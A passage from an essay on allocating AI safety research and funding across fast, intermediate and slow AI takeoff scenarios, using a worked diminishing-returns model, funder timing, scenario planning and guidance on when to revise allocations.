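| The field's best allocation | 43 | 57 | 0 |
| Value of one more unit after that | 0.0032 | 0.0032 | 0.00015 |

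The field does best if it always puts its next unit where that unit is worth most. The first 20 units all go to fast takeoff, which brings total work there to 40 units. One more unit there is then worth 0.005, the same as in an intermediate takeoff. The field should divide the other 80 units so that the two values stay equal as they fall.

A shortcut gives the same result. Fast and intermediate takeoff will receive 220 units between them, including other people's work. Dividing that total in proportion to their weights, 0.2 and 0.5, gives about 63 units for fast takeoff and 157 for intermediate. Subtracting what others will do leaves 43 and 57. A unit for slow takeoff would do only about a twentieth as much good as a unit for either of the other two scenarios.

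Fast takeoff gets 43 percent of the effort, though its probability is 20 percent. In his essay on broad timelines, Ord also recommends putting more effort into early AI than its probability alone would warrant, and he calls this hedging. The shift here follows from how little work others will do, so it doesn't require special caution about the worst case.

The best allocation depends heavily on how tractable fast takeoff is and how much of others' work in slow takeoff goes to the problem the field cares about. If the whole field prepared for an intermediate takeoff, its last unit would be worth 0.5/200, or 0.0025. The first unit for fast takeoff is worth 0.01 times its tractability, so fast takeoff should get nothing if its tractability is below a quarter. Slow takeoff should get nothing if all 1,000 units of others' work go to that problem. If only 40 do, because the rest go to faults that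 customers notice, the best allocation is about 41 for fast, 53 for intermediate and 6 for slow.

### Why a field should spread its effort

Diminishing returns are the main reason to divide the work. In the example, putting all 100 units into fast takeoff would produce 79 percent of the gain from the best allocation, and putting them all into intermediate takeoff would produce 76 percent.

Uncertainty about the probabilities is a weaker reason to divide effort than it sounds, because a planner who thinks the chance of a fast takeoff is equally likely to be 10 or 30 percent should act on 20 percent. But a divided field loses less if its estimates are badly wrong. The table gives the gain from three allocations as a share of the best possible gain, first if the estimates are right and then for each of two ways they could be wrong.

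| Allocation | Estimates are right | Fast takeoff's tractability is 0.25 | Fast is 40% likely, intermediate 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| All to fast | 79% | 26% | 100% |
| All to intermediate | 76% | 100% | 29% |
| 43 to fast, 57 to intermediate | 100% | 82% | 83% |

Concentrating on one scenario could waste about three-quarters of the possible gain, while the divided field never loses more than a fifth.

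*We Need Breadth-First AI Safety Plans* makes a related argument for having several independent paths to success. A plan that needs five independent conditions, each 80 percent likely, has about a 33 percent chance of working. Two independent plans with a 20 percent chance each do slightly better, with a 36 percent chance that at least one will work.

People in the field also have different skills. Someone who has spent ten years in a foreign ministry would probably achieve more by working on treaties than by looking for hidden faults in AI models, even if the average person would achieve the same with either.

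Some work helps at more than one speed. Suppose the field finds 30 units of work that are 70 percent as useful as specialized work in both a fast and an intermediate takeoff. Those units are worth 21 units of specialized work in each scenario. The field should then put about 25 of its remaining 70 units into fast takeoff and 45 into intermediate, and its gain rises by about 8 percent. It should do more of this work if it can find any, but there may not be much that is nearly as useful as specialized work at both speeds.

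### When one person should specialize

*Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* (Wiblin, August 2026), a summary of an interview with Ord, reports his view that governments and the safety community should make sure somebody is working on each plausible timeframe, though individuals do not each have to cover them all. Ord was discussing when AI will arrive, but the same reasoning applies to takeoff speed.

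A single person is too small a part of the field for diminishing returns to matter. In the worked example, adding one unit to fast takeoff lowers the value of the next unit by less than 2 percent, so a researcher has no reason to switch after contributing it. Skill also usually brings increasing returns. If it takes two years to become useful in a specialty, someone with five years to work will have three productive years after learning one specialty, but only one after learning two.

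Once the field has reached its best allocation, another unit does equal good whether it goes toward fast or intermediate takeoff, so people should choose by what they are good at. Before that, they need to know what others are choosing. If 100 people each decided independently, based on the value of the field's first unit, all would prepare for fast takeoff. Another unit devoted to fast takeoff would then be worth 0.0017, a third of its value if devoted to intermediate takeoff.

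People may also avoid working on an unlikely scenario for bad reasons. Cotton-Barratt points out that people hate being wrong and looking silly, so it is hard to ask someone to spend twenty years preparing for an event that probably won't happen, when the work will look wasted afterward. He thinks this deters people from working on AI that arrives soon more than the appeal of close, concrete problems attracts them, and he concludes that the field should seek more work that assumes AI will come soon. Because that work may be quite different from work for later AI, he also suggests a portfolio of separate efforts instead of a single strategy meant to handle both well.

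Ord describes a similar fear of feeling like a "chump" after spending years on a project that AI suddenly makes obsolete. He thinks it is a mistake to choose a plan to minimize regret. A five-year project might lose 20 or even 50 percent of its expected value because AI could arrive first, but it is still the better choice if it would otherwise do ten times as much good as the alternative. Ord once thought there was no time to write another book about existential risk. He now thinks that argument was weaker than it seemed, because a book takes about five years to have an effect and he puts the chance of transformative AI in that time at about 1 in 5.

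Some people have reason not to specialize in one scenario. A student who hasn't yet chosen a field can learn skills that are useful in several scenarios. The head of a large funder controls enough money to change the returns in each scenario, and so has to consider how the whole field should divide its effort among them.

### People who can start now and money that takes time

A researcher who already understands the problem can start work immediately, but a grant produces nothing until a grantmaker has awarded it and a founder has hired people. Forethought expects a shortage of talent rather than money if full automation of AI research comes soon. Its researchers doubt that anyone could usefully spend tens of billions of dollars when there is little time to start projects and train people.

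Dozens of philanthropists hope to spend about that much on AI safety and governance over the next several years, according to *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, a May 2026 recruitment post from Coefficient Giving. A new grantmaker there would probably direct more than $30 million in the first year. Without that hire, the money usually stays in an account for another year. One commenter doubted this and named five organizations that they thought could each use another $10 million well. The post's author replied that such organizations may want other funders, may have projects that fall below Coefficient Giving's bar, or may be waiting for staff to investigate them. In ordinary times, such a queue delays progress by a year, but in a two-month takeoff the organizations at the back might get nothing.

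Some models of giving leave out this delay. *How do AI timelines affect the urgency of working on AI safety?* assumes donors can instantly turn any amount of money into research, which is a tolerable simplification for a slow takeoff but not for a fast one. Center on Long-Term Risk's *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* instead models a philanthropist who builds up a stock of research and influence, with diminishing returns and possibly a "fire alarm" shortly before AGI. In that model, funders who spend just over 1 percent of their capital a year may do as much as 40 percent worse than those who follow the best spending schedule.

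Suppose a funder controls all 100 units in the worked example, but because of the delay, only half the money it spends on fast takeoff becomes useful work in time. The best allocation is then about 29 units for fast takeoff and 71 for intermediate takeoff, compared with 43 and 57 for people who can start at once.

The timing of spending also differs. Work aimed at a fast takeoff has to be funded and finished before takeoff starts. For an intermediate takeoff, a funder could hold some money back to pay for AI researchers. Forethought points out that once an AI system can do a particular job, a funder can pay for as many equally skilled copies as it likes without searching for them. But the funder would need computing contracts and people who can check the results, and it should arrange both beforehand.

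### Sorting work by the speed it suits

Advice about which work to do often sorts projects by how long they take to produce results. Forethought, for example, considers outreach to high school students much less valuable if AI research is fully automated by 2027 than if that happens in 2035 or 2045. That comparison is about timelines, and a project that takes years can still be useful if takeoff is fast. If takeoff begins in 2035 and lasts two months, a student who entered the field in 2027 will have had eight years to contribute.

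Forethought values supporting candidates for junior political office more on longer timelines because the candidates can rise to more influential positions. But a politician who reached high office before takeoff would also need time during takeoff to pass laws or negotiate, unless the main decisions had already been made. A planner should therefore ask how long a project takes to finish and how much time people will need to use the result.

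| Kind of work | Speed it suits best | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Emergency plans that use methods companies already have | Fast | Nobody will have time to write them once takeoff begins |
| Tests for hidden faults, and ways to check AI-written research | Fast and intermediate | People can finish them beforehand, and AI researchers will need them |
| Trained auditors and arrangements for paying AI researchers | Intermediate | There is time to use them but little time to create them |
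| New treaties and laws | Intermediate or slow | They take years unless governments prepare them in advance |
| Protection of open debate and human influence | Slow | They need lasting institutions, and few companies gain from paying for them |
| Containment of present AI agents | Any | AI companies already have strong reasons to pay for it |

As the last row shows, a project's usefulness alone is not a reason for a donor to fund it. The table is a judgment about typical projects, so exceptions are possible. For example, a treaty clause that takes effect automatically when a company's model passes some test could help even in a fast takeoff, if governments had already signed it and inspectors were in place.

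Another advantage of preparing for a fast takeoff is that people can move to other problems if takeoff turns out to be slower. Forethought makes a similar point about researchers who prepare for short timelines. People who planned to start work during a slow takeoff could not recover the lost time if it turned out to be fast. But treaties, new fields of research and other slow projects also need an early start.

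### Scenario planning

All these calculations need probabilities, and people's estimates of them differ by large factors. Scenario planning sets that disagreement aside at first. Planners describe several plausible futures, check how each strategy would do in every one, and look for strategies that do well across many of them or fail in some particular way.

Convergence Analysis, a research group, recommends the method for AI governance because forecasts of AI have been poor. It cites an analysis of a 2019 tournament on AI progress in which Metaculus users narrowly beat chance. In a tournament on existential risks, experts and skilled forecasters still disagreed about AI after months of debate.

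Planners build scenarios from a few uncertain features of the world, such as takeoff speed or the difficulty of alignment. Three values for each of those two give nine futures, few enough to consider one at a time, but the number grows quickly as features are added. One study of European competition law had 486 combinations, so it examined each feature separately. This misses effects that appear only in combination. For example, pausing training for two weeks to interpret a worrying test result might work in a fast takeoff if the company leads by six months, but not if a rival is three days behind. Another study had 14 features and more than 15 million combinations. It surveyed experts and used a computer to find four scenarios that represented clusters of their forecasts, so it again relied on expert forecasts.

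A smaller exercise can still be useful. CFG's *The future of AI*, written for European policymakers, combines fast or gradual progress with centralized or decentralized development to produce five scenarios, each with two endings. In the Plateau scenario, AI progress stalls for lack of data, and cheap models that anyone can download spread widely. In the first ending, a last enormous training run disappoints, and people gradually learn to use the tools they have. In the second, the run succeeds, and an open model soon matches its results. By the end of 2027, outsiders have removed the open model's safeguards, and a wave of automated hacking follows. A government that built its public services on open models would do well in the first ending but could face a crisis in the second, even though the two futures look the same until mid-2027.

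Scenarios can also go out of date. In the Plateau scenario, progress flattens by late 2026, but METR found it speeding up at Anthropic at that time. A scenario that events have contradicted shouldn't be kept just to complete the set.

The method cannot entirely replace probability estimates. An ideal strategy would work in every future, but Convergence Analysis concedes that most will work in some and fail in others, so planners still have to judge which futures are more likely. But the method shows them which forecasts matter. If two strategies would produce different results only in a takeoff shorter than six months, planners can focus on estimating the chance of such a takeoff.

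### How funders and organizations divide their effort

No major funder appears to have published how much it spends on fast-takeoff and slow-takeoff scenarios. The closest information comes from Coefficient Giving and concerns timelines rather than takeoff speed. In 2025 it created a team to work out what to do if transformative AI arrives within a few years. The team also starts new projects, according to Coefficient Giving's profile of the team's leader, Claire Zabel. Its other AI teams cover particular subjects and, by Coefficient Giving's account, hedge across timelines. That account doesn't give the short-timelines team's share of the budget.

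A newer team is preparing for a more drawn-out transition. In *A Long Sequence of Small, Correct Decisions*, Watney says he is building the team to strengthen the institutions that will have to deal with powerful AI. He objects to the idea that transformative AI will arrive at a single moment and that a single solution, such as one treaty or one alignment breakthrough, will be enough. This work is mostly suited to intermediate and slow takeoffs, because institutions need time between decisions to make a long sequence of them.

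As Coefficient Giving's staff came to expect AI sooner, they put more effort into identifying gaps and recruiting founders to fill them, and closed a public call for proposals to make time for it. This approach takes far more staff time per dollar than judging applications. But it can correct a poor allocation more directly, because applicants propose what they already know how to do and may not propose any work for a neglected scenario.

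Smaller funders are harder to compare. *AI safety funder bulletin* describes them by details such as grant size and the people they support. One fund gives $5,000 to $200,000 to individuals and new projects, and another makes quick grants to people starting out. A quick grant could help someone finish a small project before a fast takeoff, but its speed doesn't show which takeoff the recipient is preparing for.

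The AI company Anthropic has published a plan with three scenarios for how hard AI safety will be, from optimistic to pessimistic. According to Convergence Analysis, the company works on making AI safer and on measuring how safe it is, and expects both to be useful in all three. In the pessimistic scenario, if its safety methods failed, that would be evidence that the problem has no solution, and its measurements could help convince others of this. The plan therefore spreads effort across levels of difficulty, but it doesn't cover how the work would change if takeoff lasted two months.

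Greenblatt would aim most work at his Plans C and D, which cover scenarios where AI companies make some effort with limited support. Ord thinks governments and academics should do more to prepare for AI arriving early. He thinks people already working on AI safety hedge strongly towards early arrival and may be betting on it, but he is unsure because nobody can see the field's full portfolio of work.

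Each funder could ask its grantees to name the takeoff speeds at which their work would still be useful, and publish the totals, at little expense. The field would then have a rough count of the projects useful at each speed within a year. The answers could also help check a single project's assumptions.

### Common mistakes

Taking the exact answer too seriously is a mistake. In the worked example, fast takeoff could get anywhere from 20 to 70 of the 100 units, and the field would still achieve about 95 percent of the best possible gain. Arguing over whether the right number is 43 or 50 is a waste of time, since the gain differs by less than half a percent. It is more useful to find out whether fast takeoff's tractability is above a quarter. Cotton-Barratt said he would hesitate to take his own models' output at face value, and Forethought's researchers found theirs just as fragile.

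Planners can also double-count work that helps in both fast and slower takeoffs. Only one takeoff will happen, so they have to weight a project's benefit at each speed by that speed's probability before adding the benefits. A funder makes a similar error if it lists the same $10 million under both scenarios without allowing for how useful the work is in each, because both scenarios will then seem better covered than they are.

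The formula also assumes that even a small amount of work has some value. When the best allocation gave slow takeoff about 6 units, that might have been too few for a working team. Moving those units to the other scenarios would reduce the total gain by less than half a percent, and raising the share to 10 would reduce it by even less. Either would be better than funding a team too small to finish anything.

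Others use uncertainty to justify planning for whichever future they prefer. Ord compares them to a mayor who hears that the volcano beside the town has a 20 percent chance of erupting next year and carries on as before, because the experts also consider it credible that it won't. *Non-AI grantmakers should be pricing in AGI timelines more* gives the example of global health and climate funders, most of whom failed to prepare in 2023 and 2024 for a Trump victory, although its probability was about 50 percent. His administration then dismantled USAID, the US foreign aid agency, and most of a major climate law.

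### When to revise the allocation

An allocation should change when the estimates behind it do, but people who switch lose some output. Suppose new evidence raises the probability of fast takeoff from 20 to 30 percent and lowers that of intermediate takeoff from 50 to 40 percent. The best allocation then shifts from 43 units for fast takeoff and 57 for intermediate takeoff to about 74 and 26. Keeping the old allocation would still achieve 94 percent of the new best gain. Moving all 31 units would be worthwhile only if the people who moved lost less than about 30 percent of their output.

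New money and new recruits should therefore move first, since redirecting them requires less retraining. Experienced people should move only if the evidence is strong or their skills transfer easily. A funder can write down in advance what would count as strong evidence, such as a controlled measurement of the research speedup from better models, and how much of its budget it would then move. This makes it harder to explain away an unwelcome result or overreact to a dramatic week of news.

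Moving money from intermediate-takeoff to fast-takeoff scenarios also requires evidence about how long takeoff will last. Coefficient Giving's president, Emily Oehlsen, attributes her shorter timelines to rapid progress in AI, coding agents, the growth of AI companies' revenue and her own use of AI. Those are reasons to spend sooner, but they are weaker evidence about whether takeoff will last three months or three years, so they don't justify moving the money on their own.

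Changes in what others do matter as much as changes in the probability of each scenario. If other people's work on fast takeoff doubled from 20 units to 40, the field's best contribution to it would fall from 43 to 29, even with no change in the probability of a fast takeoff. A large grant such as Resolution's $160 million can have that effect on one kind of research within a year or two. Funders who watch only AI progress could miss it and keep paying for work that is no longer scarce.
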